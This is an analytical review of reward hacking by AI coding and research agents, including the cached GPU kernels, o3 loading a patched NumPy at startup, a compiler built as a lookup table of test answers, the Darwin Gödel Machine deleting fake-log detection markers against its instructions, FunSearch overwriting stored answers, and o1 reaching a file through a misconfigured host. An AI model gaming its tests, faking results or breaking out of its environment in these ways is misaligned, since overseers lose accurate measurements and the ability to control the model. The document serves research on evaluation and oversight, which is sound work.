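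Barring agents from editing the harness helps, but they can still exploit it. Luo and colleagues locked the harness, the data and the reference code, and let their agents change only the kernel. Some early runs reported speedups above 1,000x. An agent had read the harness, which timed the kernel repeatedly on the same input tensors, and added a cache to the kernel that recognized them. The kernel computed the answer the first time and then returned the stored copy, which was correct.

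Luo and colleagues responded by adding rules against this kind of caching to each agent's prompt. A harness that supplied a fresh copy of the input each time would be a firmer safeguard, since it wouldn't depend on the agent following instructions. Their other results also show that the size of a speedup isn't enough to identify a fake. They accept a speedup of 1,101x over plain PyTorch for a kernel that selects the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens (pieces of text) in a sequence. If the sequence has no more than 2,048 tokens, as in 69 of the contest's 128 test cases, the kernel can return all of them without scoring any. This shortcut is valid, but the official result they cite covers a different kernel. They also say that no human reviewed the code.

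Two of the training methods also limit the reward for an extreme exploit. Dai and colleagues give the same top reward to every correct kernel that cuts the running time by more than 5 per cent against both ordinary and compiled PyTorch, so a 100x speedup earns no more than a 1.1x speedup. Li and colleagues cap the reward at 5. Kevin's reward had no such limit. Under both methods, a small cheat would still earn a good reward if the test missed it.

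Qu and colleagues checked their kernels most thoroughly. They kept official scores away from the agents, tested kernels on additional input sizes and extreme values, and added new checks when they caught an exploit. Some kernels timed several variants of themselves on the first call and then used the fastest. The team classed this as a reward hack and banned it, though it was a mild one because the kernels still did all the computation. After the ban, one kernel was about 6 per cent slower until the search made up the loss. On another problem, a kernel that fell back on a library passed every automatic check but failed code review. Its replacement ran at 0.30x the baseline speed.

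The team's best speedup on any problem was 1,062x, but it has little effect on the overall result, which is a geometric mean (the 209th root of the product of all 209 speedups). It raises that mean by only about 3 per cent, whereas it would add about 5x to an ordinary average. The kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and the agents write them faster than people can audit them. The team found no formal tool that could prove the kernels correct, because the ones it examined don't model the newest GPU operations. The evidence for correctness therefore comes from testing.

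## 2025 and 2026: how often code-improving agents exploit their tests

People found most of the exploits described so far by investigating results that looked too good. These cases show that exploits happen but not how often, because few people checked ordinary results as closely. To measure the rate, researchers need a definition of an exploit that they can apply to every run. Some compare the score an agent can see with a second score it can't see. Others have a reviewer, usually a language model, read each piece of code and decide whether it cheats.

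### Kernels that beat the test but don't speed up training

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 paper by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI, used a hidden score to measure exploits across roughly 2,400 runs. Each run gave one of three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5) 100 steps to improve a piece of code. At each step, the model proposed edits, the harness ran the visible test, and a tree search chose which version to work on next. The search could return to an earlier version and branch from it. The tasks were 43 GPU kernels from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of hard optimization problems such as scheduling and packing. The researchers reprint the paper in full in an appendix to *SpecBench*.

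For the kernels, the visible score was the speedup of the kernel running alone. The hidden score was based on how fast a complete network trained with the kernel in it. Zhao and colleagues counted a hack when the visible speedup was above 1x but the hidden one was 1x or less, or when the hidden test failed outright. By this definition, 73.8 per cent of the kernel optimizations were hacks.

The definition catches kernels that exploit their tests. The researchers' examples include code that disables gradients (the numbers training uses to adjust a network), works only for a few array shapes, or changes the numerical precision of the whole program. But the definition can also catch correct kernels. Suppose an operation takes 2 seconds of a 100-second training run, and a new kernel does it correctly at 1.5 times the speed. Training now takes 99.3 seconds, and normal variation in timing can easily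 hide a gain that small. If the hidden measurement comes out at 1x or below, the kernel counts as a hack. The 73.8 per cent is therefore best read as the share of optimizations whose visible speedup was misleading, for whatever reason.

On ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a limited set of test cases, while the hidden score came from the full set. An algorithm that improves on the limited set but not on the full set has overfitted, which also happens in honest work. The rate on ALE-Bench was 46.8 per cent.

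The table shows each model's results without any countermeasure. The hacking gap is the visible improvement minus the hidden one, each measured relative to the baseline.

| Model | Kernels: hacking rate | Kernels: gap | Algorithms: hacking rate | Algorithms: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% | 1.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% | 0.83 |

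Claude had the highest rate on kernels and the lowest on algorithms, while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on kernels and the highest on algorithms. GPT-5.1-Codex also had the largest average gap on kernels, so its misleading speedups there occurred less often but were larger. These results don't show that any one model is the worst overall. The algorithm figures are also uncertain because they come from ten problems, with margins of error of up to 19 points either way.

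The gap between the share of kernel tasks with a visible gain and the share with a hidden gain grew as the search went on, from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 points at step 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements and that later ones increasingly select exploits. This is consistent with testing more candidates, which gives more chances to find an exploit, but lucky timings could account for part of the growth. It is also unclear why the gap at step 100 is so far below the 73.8 per cent, since the two measures should nearly match.

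### Asking the model to check itself

Zhao and colleagues also tried a countermeasure they call retrospection. The model reviews the search history, including the code changes and scores, and judges whether it is exploiting the benchmark. If it finds signs that it is, later prompts include a warning. The tests and the scoring stay the same. In three configurations this review happened at random after a set share of steps, and in a fourth it happened whenever the visible score reached a new best.

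| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels: hacking rate | Algorithms: hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The 15 per cent setting cut the kernel rate by 17 points, while 10 and 20 per cent did not help. There is no obvious reason for reviews to work only at that frequency, so the drop is probably due in part to chance or to some unreported difference between the runs. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because that is when an exploit would first appear. It cut the kernel rate by 19 points but raised the rate on algorithms by 21. Even the best result left well over half of the kernel optimizations misleading, which is poor compared with what robust-kbench and the training rules for Kevin achieved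 by changing the tests or the rewards.

### Hidden tests for whole programs

The same four researchers later tested agents on much larger programs in *SpecBench*. An agent builds one of 30 programs from a written specification. The programs range from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. For example, a database's visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test runs a query that does both. The specification already requires such combinations, so the hidden tests don't add to it.

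Agents reached nearly perfect visible scores in most settings, but their hidden scores varied widely. The worst gaps between the two grew with task size. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Zhao and colleagues also read the generated programs and classified the failures. Deliberate exploits were rare. The most common failure was that an agent had written each feature as a separate piece of code, and the pieces could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The researchers say the agent that wrote it was not deliberately hacking, though the 65-point gap counts as reward hacking in their main measure.

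The rare deliberate cases are much better evidence about intent. In one, OpenAI's Codex agent had to build a compiler, which translates programs written in the C language into instructions a computer can run. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the machine, and stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" then recognized each test program and returned the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Unlike a dropped line of code, which can be an accident, a lookup table of test answers has no plausible purpose except to cheat the tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had produced a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search was also at fault, because it discarded that compiler in favour of the table.

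A second compiler shows that the measure can count failures that are not cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under constant human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 test programs and nothing from *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests but only 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. Zhao and colleagues treat the 14.5-point gap as reward hacking, but "untested requirement" would be a fairer description, since the developers' suite had checked only valid programs.

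Adding more visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers showed agents tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler it grew by 25 points. They argue that extra tests help an agent that could already do the work and may harm one that struggles to satisfy them all.

### GSO and a model that reads the patches

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark that tests how well models can speed up real software, such as the numerical library NumPy. A model succeeds if its patch keeps the software correct and achieves at least 95 per cent of a human expert's speedup. GSO's developers suspected that some successful patches exploited the benchmark, so they built a detector that uses GPT-5 to review each patch. The detector gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short list of criteria.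 GPT-5 judges several times, independently, whether the model's patch exploits the benchmark, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

On average, the detector classed about 30 per cent of a model's attempts as hacks. The correctness tests caught some of them, but an average of 18 per cent of attempts were hacks that still passed. The developers' headline figure, that up to 30 per cent of a model's attempts are hacks the tests miss, comes from OpenAI's o3, which had the highest rate of any model. Only 1 to 5 per cent of all attempts were hacks that also met the 95 per cent speed requirement, because most hacks were not fast enough. Even so, o3 fell from second place to sixth when the developers adjusted their rankings for hacks.

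The developers tuned the detector and its criteria by checking hundreds of its detections by hand. This should limit false accusations, but it can't reveal how many hacks the detector missed, because those are among the patches it cleared. The developers published no error rate with these results. *SpecBench* cites mixed evidence on how well language models detect reward hacking. On the EvilGenie benchmark, language-model judges detected it better than hidden tests did, but on another benchmark, TRACE, GPT-5.2 found only 63 per cent of the hacks.

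A judge that reads code can also be misled by its comments. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began writing simple scripts with comments that listed impressive but unrelated skills, and the second copied those lists into its labels. The researchers fixed this by giving the second model the code without its comments. GSO's detector reads the whole patch, which would normally include any comments written by the model being checked.

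The examples GSO's developers published differ in how deliberate they look. In the most elaborate, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at startup. The file removed the benchmark's copy of NumPy from the places where Python looks for libraries, loaded a different copy already on the machine, and inserted o3's own fast function into it. The benchmark then timed this second copy, which o3 had not been asked to improve.

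By contrast, a patch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a quick check for whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but the check looked only at the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes, so the software returns rows 0 to 4, with row 3 in place of row 7. A hurried programmer could make the same mistake. Both patches count equally towards the rate, and GSO's developers admit that what should count as a hack can be surprisingly unclear.

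### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing markers

Individual cases can show how an exploit arises inside a search in more detail than rates like these. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Two of its senior authors, Robert Lange and Jeff Clune, also worked on Sakana's earlier systems. In each round, an agent from an archive examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its code to add it. The system then tests the new version, and agents with higher scores are more likely to produce the next ones. In the main experiment, the language model stayed the same while the program around it changed, and the share of SWE-bench tasks (repairs to real software) that the agent solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

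The paper describes two separate events: the agent faked its test logs in one and removed the markers used to detect faked logs in the other. People sometimes combine them into a single story in which the agent removed the markers to hide its own faking.

The fake log came first. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history of earlier commands in its prompt, it sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running anything. In the paper's example, the model reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, but none had run. Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination, meaning that the model generated plausible but false text. Nothing had selected for this behavior, and they treated it as a fault to fix.

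They then set the system a new goal of reducing these false reports. The harness wrote markers into the log whenever the agent really used a tool, and a checking function searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2. After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by honest means, for example by deleting reports of tool calls that had never happened. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, although its instructions told it not to change that code. Without markers in the log, false reports could continue undetected.

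The explicit instruction makes this stronger evidence than the timeout edit in The AI Scientist, where nobody has pointed to a rule that the model broke. However, the edit to the markers looks like ordinary cleanup. It replaced them with a tidier data format, under the comment "Use structured format instead of text markers". Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checking functions from the agent. An agent that reorganized its log, ignored one instruction and happened to break the check would have earned the same perfect score, and the search would have favoured it as a parent. The printed code is consistent with either sabotage or an accident.

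Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits were more common when the agent could see the checking functions. They report no numbers for this comparison, but it suggests that some of the agents were using what they read about the check, rather than finding exploits through blind selection alone.

### FunSearch and the stored answer

FunSearch, an older system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, searched directly for solutions to problems. It used a language model to write and vary short programs and an automatic evaluator to score them. It is best known for its work on a combinatorics problem, finding the largest set of points in a grid with no three in a line, where it made the biggest improvement in 20 years to one of the known bounds.

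Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, described its exploits in an account that Dharna and colleagues published in 2026. On some tasks, the harness compared a program's output with a stored correct answer. Novikov said FunSearch "figured out the address of memory where the golden answer lives" and changed the contents to make the answer easier to match. For example, if the stored answer were (0, 0.5, 3), a program could overwrite it with zeros and then return zeros.

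This exploit goes further than the memory reuse in Sakana's harness. The idle kernel returned a correct answer that PyTorch had left in memory, whereas the FunSearch program altered the answer that the harness used for comparison. Both were possible because the candidate's code ran where it could reach the harness's data. Novikov also listed several cruder exploits, in which programs changed their input arguments or global variables, or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected real ones. He thought that systems that judge a model's code by running it are probably more vulnerable to such exploits than systems that evolve a more restricted kind of object.

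Novikov also described the models of the time as very simple, and credited FunSearch's success to step-by-step selection among programs. That makes a planned attack by the model unlikely, although it also seems unlikely that selection would find a program that wrote to the right address by pure chance. Novikov worked on the system, so the incident probably did happen. But his account doesn't include the code, the task or a count of how often it happened, so it can't be used to estimate a rate.

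### Do better models cheat less?

In *SpecBench*, models with higher scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. Dharna and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that the knowledge in large language models "supercharges" this kind of failure. In one of their examples, from the video game NetHack, an agent had to descend through a dungeon to find a character called the Oracle. An agent trained on rewards derived from a language model succeeded 40 per cent of the time by eating a yellow mould on the first level, which made it hallucinate, and then waiting until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods had never found this trick, and the agent's developers suspected that the better guidance had led the agent to it.

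The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A weak model often fails hidden tests because it can't build the program properly, and *SpecBench* counts that failure in the same gap as a deliberate exploit. Better models could easily shrink the gap while also becoming able to write exploits like o3's startup file. To show whether they do, a study would have to report deliberate exploits separately for each model, and it would need many runs because these exploits are so rare.

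Models differ in training as well as general ability. *SpecBench* cites a study by Thaman (2026) in which reinforcement learning after the main training raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent. The program around the model matters too. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, the hacking rate on KernelBench tasks fell from 55 per cent for the original agent to 39 and then 32 per cent after successive rewrites of its program. The comparison agent that the paper labels "human" also hacked 39 per cent of the time.

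These rates range from under 1 per cent to more than 80 per cent, largely because the researchers counted different things. A model's exploit rate means little unless the reader also knows the tasks, the agent program and the definition of a hack.

### Isolation and checking in later research systems

Sakana AI's position has changed since 2024, when it presented The AI Scientist's edits as bloopers. In a 2026 announcement of a laboratory for self-improving AI, the company lists "agents that find shortcuts around the constraints they were given" among the failures it has seen, and calls such failures the central engineering problem of the field. The announcement also says that *Nature* published an account of The AI Scientist on 26 March 2026. According to Dharna and colleagues, one of the system's papers has also passed peer review at a workshop. Peer review is an outside check on the manuscript,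 but reviewers rarely run a paper's code, so it offers little protection against a faulty experiment script.

Among systems from the same circle of researchers, the Darwin Gödel Machine shows the clearest change in isolation. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in a sandbox with limited network access and a strict time limit on each execution. They also recorded every change and its parent, which makes it possible to trace an exploit to the edit that introduced it. These measures follow much of the advice in the first AI Scientist paper, but they did not prevent the removal of the markers, which took place entirely within the code the agent was free to edit.

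*Scientist World* (2026), a system from another group, goes further in separating the agent from the harness. The agent works in a container and never starts an experiment itself. At the end of each turn it writes a request in a file, and the harness checks the request, counts it against the budget and schedules the job. Here, The AI Scientist would have had to request four hours, and the harness could have rejected the request. The agent can read but not change the program that validates its results, and it can't see the accounting files or the record of its own run.

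Read-only access to the test would not have stopped Sakana's idle kernel, which passed the test without editing it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) compares its system with both versions of The AI Scientist and acknowledges that the system has this weakness. It describes the system's verification as "only as complete as its task-specific evaluators and rubrics", which may miss errors of method or unintended reward shortcuts.

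## Why both cases were handled as engineering errors

Sakana responded to both episodes with technical fixes. In 2024 it recommended stricter sandboxing, and in 2025 it strengthened its harness, apologized and promised new results. It published no study of what the models had been trying to do in either case, although observers discussed a connection with AI alignment in both years and Sakana did so itself in 2025.

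### What people said at the time

The first reactions in August 2024 were alarmed. News stories described an AI that had rewritten its own code, and the blog post *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* reproduced similar reactions from social media. One writer observed that the agent had removed obstacles to pursue an unrelated goal, as an old worry about AI predicts. The campaign group Pause AI warned that such "bloopers" would stop being funny once AI could spread across computers by itself, and others replied that they would still find them funny.

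Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term risks of technology, was more careful. He thought that whether the timeout edit was an example of instrumental convergence depended largely on how well the system understood what it was doing. He asked whether anyone knew how it scored on situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances. Another reader said the models of the day were generally bad at this, but nobody in the discussion had a measurement for The AI Scientist itself.

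People who looked at how the system worked then accepted the engineering explanation. Scott Alexander's September 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* relied on Jimmy Koppel, the only person Alexander could find who had looked into the case in depth. Koppel pointed out that Aider works by showing a language model an error and asking for a fix. If the error is a timeout, the obvious fix is to remove the timeout. Alexander concluded that the system hadn't really been trying to get more resources.

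He seems to have missed the longer rebuttal on the forum, which had reached much the same conclusion from the released code. He also repeated some of the original mistakes, writing that the system had edited "its own code" and that it had run out of time to write a good paper, when the two-hour limit applied to a single experiment.

In February 2025, Sakana itself described the incident as an alignment problem. In a statement on X, which *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, the company warned that evolutionary search with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". It promised to discuss the effects of "LLM reward hacking" and how to mitigate it. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, said in an interview summarized by Techmeme that the system had "cheated".

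Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the exploit in his newsletter under the label "Fun stuff – reward hacking". The same issue opened with a study by Palisade Research in which two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes cheated when told to beat a strong chess program. Among other things, o1-preview replaced its opponent in the game's script and overwrote the board. Clark recommended "the Sakana AI CUDA blooper" as another fun example.

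However, Clark left the cheating out when he explained why the CUDA work mattered. He said AI-written kernels would speed up AI development, and he expected at least one to be in wide use by the end of 2025. He also got the exploit slightly wrong, writing that the system gave itself a high score "without actually testing". The harness did test the kernel, which passed because the right answer was still in memory. Clark's description makes the exploit sound more like the chess cheating than the evidence supports.

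Most of the other reactions on the notes page concern Sakana's competence. Apart from the company's own statement, none of the posts mentions alignment or reward hacking. The page is a small, mostly Japanese selection, so it can't show what everyone thought. But it fits what happened next, which was a new harness, lower numbers and a paper about better benchmarks. People therefore did handle both cases as engineering errors, though what they said only partly fits that description.

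### Sakana had not checked its results

On 21 February 2025, the AI researcher Shane Gu wrote in Japanese that people had criticized The AI Scientist too, but that the AI CUDA Engineer was awful. He called it a "prompt paper", meaning that it only used other companies' models. He complained that Sakana had made a grand announcement without running even the intuitive tests, and doubted that a company unable to do basic evaluation could build products.

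Others were harsher. Gu was responding to a post claiming that a professional NVIDIA engineer had found the work full of errors within an hour of its release. WirelessWire News asked in a headline whether Sakana had been bait all along, a pun on fishing. Someone else published a review of Sakana's mistakes with code that readers could run themselves.

These critics were largely right about the facts. The kernel was slower than PyTorch when timed properly, and METR had described the same flaw six days before the announcement. In the 2024 case, both sides of the forum argument agreed with a similar complaint, that Sakana had let a model write and run code with hardly any sandbox.

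One user on X defended Sakana. By this user's account, the company had compared outputs as a stand-in for checking that two programs do the same calculation, and an earlier result had passed the check when a kernel behaved unexpectedly. That is a good diagnosis, and the user posted it within days. The user also said that the fault could be detected only after the event, but Sakana could have tested for it before publishing by running its fastest kernels before PyTorch or in a fresh process.

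The same user objected to people calling the work a "joke paper" and a "malicious lie", and insisted that nobody had intended the fault. The question of intent in 2025 was therefore about Sakana's staff, and critics wanted to know whether the company had misled its readers or merely been careless. Nobody posting on the notes page asked whether a model had meant to beat the test.

Sakana deserves blame for failing to check, but that doesn't make the case irrelevant to alignment, because every reward hack needs a flaw in the measure. In the case of this kernel, the company's test was weak and the search exploited it. Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that designers would leave such flaws, so Sakana's carelessness fits their prediction. It is also a little worrying that the results that most needed checking were the ones the company most wanted to be true.

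### The people who found the fault were measuring speed

@main_horse timed a kernel and found it slow, and Lucas Beyer then looked for the bug. Neither needed a theory about the model. In his interview, Ha gave a far lower range for the real speedup than Sakana had announced.

The outsiders who first made the 2024 case famous already wrote about AI risk. They had two screenshots and a paragraph about safety in Sakana's paper, but no number to check, so they argued about motives. The identity of the first critics probably shaped the discussion in both years, but this is an inference, since none of the participants gives it as a reason.

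That explanation is also incomplete. Clark follows AI safety closely and included a chess-cheating study in the same issue, yet he still ended on speed. A better explanation may be that the speed claim was the only part of the case that outsiders could test. Sakana had released the kernels, so anyone with a suitable GPU could measure their speed, but it hasn't published evidence on whether any model planned the exploit.

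This convincingly explains what the engineers looked at, but it doesn't justify the conclusion that there was nothing else to look at. An investigation prompted by one problem isn't evidence about other problems it didn't examine.

### A fix existed and nobody was hurt

Both cases had obvious remedies, a stricter sandbox for The AI Scientist in 2024 and a better harness for the AI CUDA Engineer in 2025. The damage was also small. The AI Scientist wasted some of its creators' time and disk space. The AI CUDA Engineer's false speedups took up readers' time and may have led some people to trust kernels that don't work.

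The AI Scientist's creators still rely on the first point. In a 2026 statement, Dharna and colleagues say that such attempts are easy to spot and patch at current levels of ability. The timeout edit was easy to spot, but Sakana missed the idle kernel even though it had checked its top kernels by hand before release.

How researchers fix a problem can also determine what people call it. Dharna and colleagues give an example from the video game StarCraft II, where researchers trained agents to control army units in combat. The agents learned to walk out of the combat area, which made the game's built-in AI take over. The researchers changed the boundary to prevent this, so the collection classes the behaviour as breaking a constraint. Dharna and colleagues write that if the researchers had penalized the agents instead, the same behaviour would count as hacking the reward.

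Sakana probably treated its case as an engineering error for a similar reason. It repaired the test, which made the exploit look like a bug. If it had retrained a model to stop writing such kernels, the exploit would have looked like an alignment problem. Kevin's developers, for example, described their model's exploits as reward hacking when they changed its reward.

Dharna and colleagues argue that patching one exploit at a time can't reliably prevent the next, and that people can't inspect enough outputs by hand as models find more exploits. The CUDA case supports this fairly well, since Sakana's revision removed two false examples from the abstract but added another.

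The small harm was a good reason not to panic, but it is weak evidence about whether the episodes were warning signs, because a warning sign is by definition a mild, early version of a more serious problem. Dismissing cases because they were harmless would rule out every useful warning.

### Selection can preserve an accident

The best reason not to read intent into the CUDA case is that a search that ranks kernels by speed can preserve a faulty one by accident. The user who defended Sakana came close to this argument by saying that an unexpected behaviour had let an old result through. Nobody quoted on the notes page fully explained the role of selection, so one can't say that this argument persuaded people at the time.

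This reason doesn't apply to The AI Scientist, which kept no population of competing programs. Koppel's point about Aider plays a similar role there. His explanation does involve a purpose, but only the very local one of getting rid of the error.

The lack of evidence for a deliberate exploit is less reassuring because some of the models involved were capable of one. Two of the models in Sakana's CUDA work, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, were the two that cheated at chess in the Palisade study without a specific prompt to do so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also wrote kernels for Sakana, cheated in that study only when the researchers specifically prompted it to.

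A deliberate exploit was still less likely here than in the chess games. The chess agents worked in a directory that held the game's files, so they could see what they were changing. To use the memory exploit on purpose, a model would have had to know or guess that the harness ran PyTorch first and that PyTorch would then give the kernel the same block of memory. A model that forgot to write the output would produce the same program, which is a much simpler explanation. Sakana's evidence gave no grounds for claiming intent or for ruling it out, since nobody has published the records that would help.

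### The alarm of 2024 had outrun the code

By the time of the CUDA announcement, alarm over Sakana's AI Scientist had already eased, because a rebuttal based on the released code had undercut the claim that the system rewrote itself. People who remembered this may have been slower to see a rogue AI the second time.

There is some evidence of a wider loss of trust. Under the 2024 post, one commenter complained that pessimists about AI demand rigour from optimists but rarely fact-check arguments for pessimism in public, and that the people who endorsed the rebuttal were mostly optimists. A well-known pessimist on the forum denied this, saying he had made dozens of similar corrections over the years and had been drafting one in this case. Neither of them counted anything, so the dispute is mainly evidence that the alarmed post had become part of an older argument.

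The story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA followed the same pattern. In 2023 the press reported the model's lie to a human worker as a sign that AI could act independently. Dharna and colleagues point out that the researchers had supplied the worker's platform, suggested hiring someone and carried out the model's clicks, but add that the model itself chose to lie. In both stories the correction was right about the set-up, but part of the original concern remained valid.

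No source says that the 2024 correction made people more cautious in 2025. Gu's post suggests otherwise, since he remembered the criticism of The AI Scientist as another case of Sakana's bad work. The correction would also have been a poor reason for caution, because the 2024 claim rested on a loose description of some screenshots, whereas in 2025 outsiders had run the kernels and the company had confirmed the exploit.

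### Money and reputation

Sakana had reasons to want the matter closed. Its 2024 funding announcement, *Announcing Our Series A*, quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the partners explaining why they had invested. He praised the company for helping to speed up scientific discovery "with NVIDIA's accelerated computing platform". The AI CUDA Engineer fit that description, since it used NVIDIA's programming language and was built for NVIDIA's chips. The Japanese news site ITmedia reported the launch under a headline about a millionfold gain in efficiency.

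A false speedup damages that kind of story, and a company in this position would naturally concentrate on restoring its numbers. But there is no evidence that commercial interest led anyone to avoid treating the failures as an alignment problem, and there is some evidence against it. Sakana itself raised reward hacking in a public apology, and if the claim about the NVIDIA engineer is true, one of the first critics worked for a Sakana investor.

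Sakana could even have had the opposite incentive, to describe the failures as cheating. "The system had found a way to cheat" is more flattering to Sakana than "we didn't run the kernel on its own", because it blames a clever machine instead of the company. The 2024 blog post had a similar effect when it described The AI Scientist as trying to increase its chance of success. In 2025, the critics who talked about missing tests were harder on Sakana than the people who talked about cheating AI. It is unknown whether anyone at Sakana chose the words for this reason, and the description was accurate, though incomplete.

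Neither episode did lasting harm to the research programme. Sakana AI says it took a year and a half to get from the first AI Scientist to publication in *Nature*, which it calls a substantial milestone. Commercial interest may explain why some of the old speedups stayed online for months, but it is a much weaker explanation for why outside engineers, who had no stake in Sakana's valuation, also talked about bugs.

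### Boredom is not an argument

For years, researchers had predicted that systems scored by a program would exploit the program, and two systems from one company then did something of the kind within seven months. The people who dismissed the cases mostly explained how they had happened, but the cases still fit the prediction, which never required the systems to be malicious.

Harm doesn't require intent either. Dharna and colleagues describe a neural network that researchers trained to control a tokamak, a reactor that holds extremely hot plasma in place with magnets. The network kept the plasma stable by using coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the researchers not to use the strategy again in case it broke the reactor. The network had no information about the strain and used whatever worked. The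 researchers removed its access to those coils, an engineering fix for a failure to specify what people wanted.

Nothing Sakana built could break a reactor, but a faulty kernel in a working product could still do damage because it might return wrong numbers without an error message. The company had also announced these kernels as a way to speed up real AI systems.

Alexander accepted Koppel's explanation but still made a version of the complaint. He listed tests once proposed for machine intelligence, such as chess, conversation and poetry, and noted that each stopped seeming impressive after a machine passed it. He suspected that the same would happen with danger, and that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it." He imagined a future in which everyone knows that AIs try to escape their computers and treats it as a routine cybersecurity problem.

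His second example was more serious than Sakana's. While testing o1 before its release, OpenAI asked the model to obtain a protected file but set up the test environment wrongly, so the file was out of reach. The model found a misconfigured part of the host system and used it to start a new environment, through which it got the file. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but wrote in the same passage that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Lu and colleagues had also given both readings, more briefly, in the AI Scientist paper.

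Alexander thought it was reasonable not to live in fear of a chatbot that invents references, but he worried that this bored reaction made it hard to draw a red line anywhere. That seems right. People who call an exploit mere engineering should be able to say which exploit they would not describe that way. Koppel's explanation meets this test, because it would fail if an agent got around a limit after being clearly told to leave it alone. Most of the 2025 commentary does not meet it because it was about Sakana.

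The case for alarm has a weakness too, because if programs have been beating their tests since at least the early experiments with digital organisms, one more example adds little to it. Sandberg also noticed this, and compared The AI Scientist's behaviour to that of EURISKO, a self-modifying program from the late 1970s. He was worried about developers' habits. In computer security, developers had put capability first and found it very hard to add protection later, and he feared that AI would likewise stay unsafe by default until a serious disaster. That argument applies equally whether the model was confused or cunning, so the rebuttal based on the code doesn't answer it.

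### The creators reclassify their own case

In 2024, the blog post on The AI Scientist presented the system's behavior as "bloopers", and the paper covered it in a paragraph on safe code execution. An August 2026 paper by Dharna and colleagues, including two of The AI Scientist's creators, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, treated it differently. The paper collects 26 anecdotes that represent the work of more than 100 researchers. Its chapter on science includes The AI Scientist and concludes that a system may find it easier to exploit research infrastructure than to do the research honestly. The paper also discusses The AI Scientist in a section on what happens when optimization targets the oversight itself.

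The new category rests on very little new evidence. The collection's list of sources counts the anecdote as new because Lu provided further details, but those are mostly about the project's ambitions, and the technical facts are unchanged from 2024. The collection explains how much of the alarming GPT-4 story came from human help, but it doesn't mention the rebuttal based on the released code of The AI Scientist, its authors' own system. A reader who knows only the 2026 version would think that The AI Scientist had attacked its sandbox.

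In their call for contributions, Dharna and colleagues asked for cases where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and presented the collection as a way to inform scientists, regulators and the public. A collection gathered this way will naturally contain cases that look unsafe. But they mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour, and looked for surprises in research with another purpose. The AI Scientist is one such case, and a side effect in ordinary work is in some ways better evidence than behaviour in a staged test.

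By that standard the AI CUDA Engineer also qualifies, arguably with a stronger claim. Its kernels exploited the scoring itself, outsiders confirmed it, and Sakana apologized. But none of the 26 anecdotes is about it, and the paper cites none of the publications on it, although the collection includes a very similar memory exploit by FunSearch. The acknowledgements thank Ha for submitting an anecdote, and another story comes from a project of his on simulated environments, so lack of contact with Sakana can't be the reason for the omission.

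Dharna and colleagues don't explain the omission. Perhaps nobody submitted the case, or perhaps they thought FunSearch covered it. The omission doesn't show that they judged the CUDA exploit to be only a bug. Still, the AI Scientist is now used as an example of a safety problem even though the evidence that it broke a rule is weaker, while the AI CUDA Engineer's confirmed false score has stayed in the literature on benchmarks.

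### What later findings changed

Two later findings make it harder to treat the exploitation of a test as a fault confined to that test. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learned reward hacking during training could also start to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. In August 2026 METR examined the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

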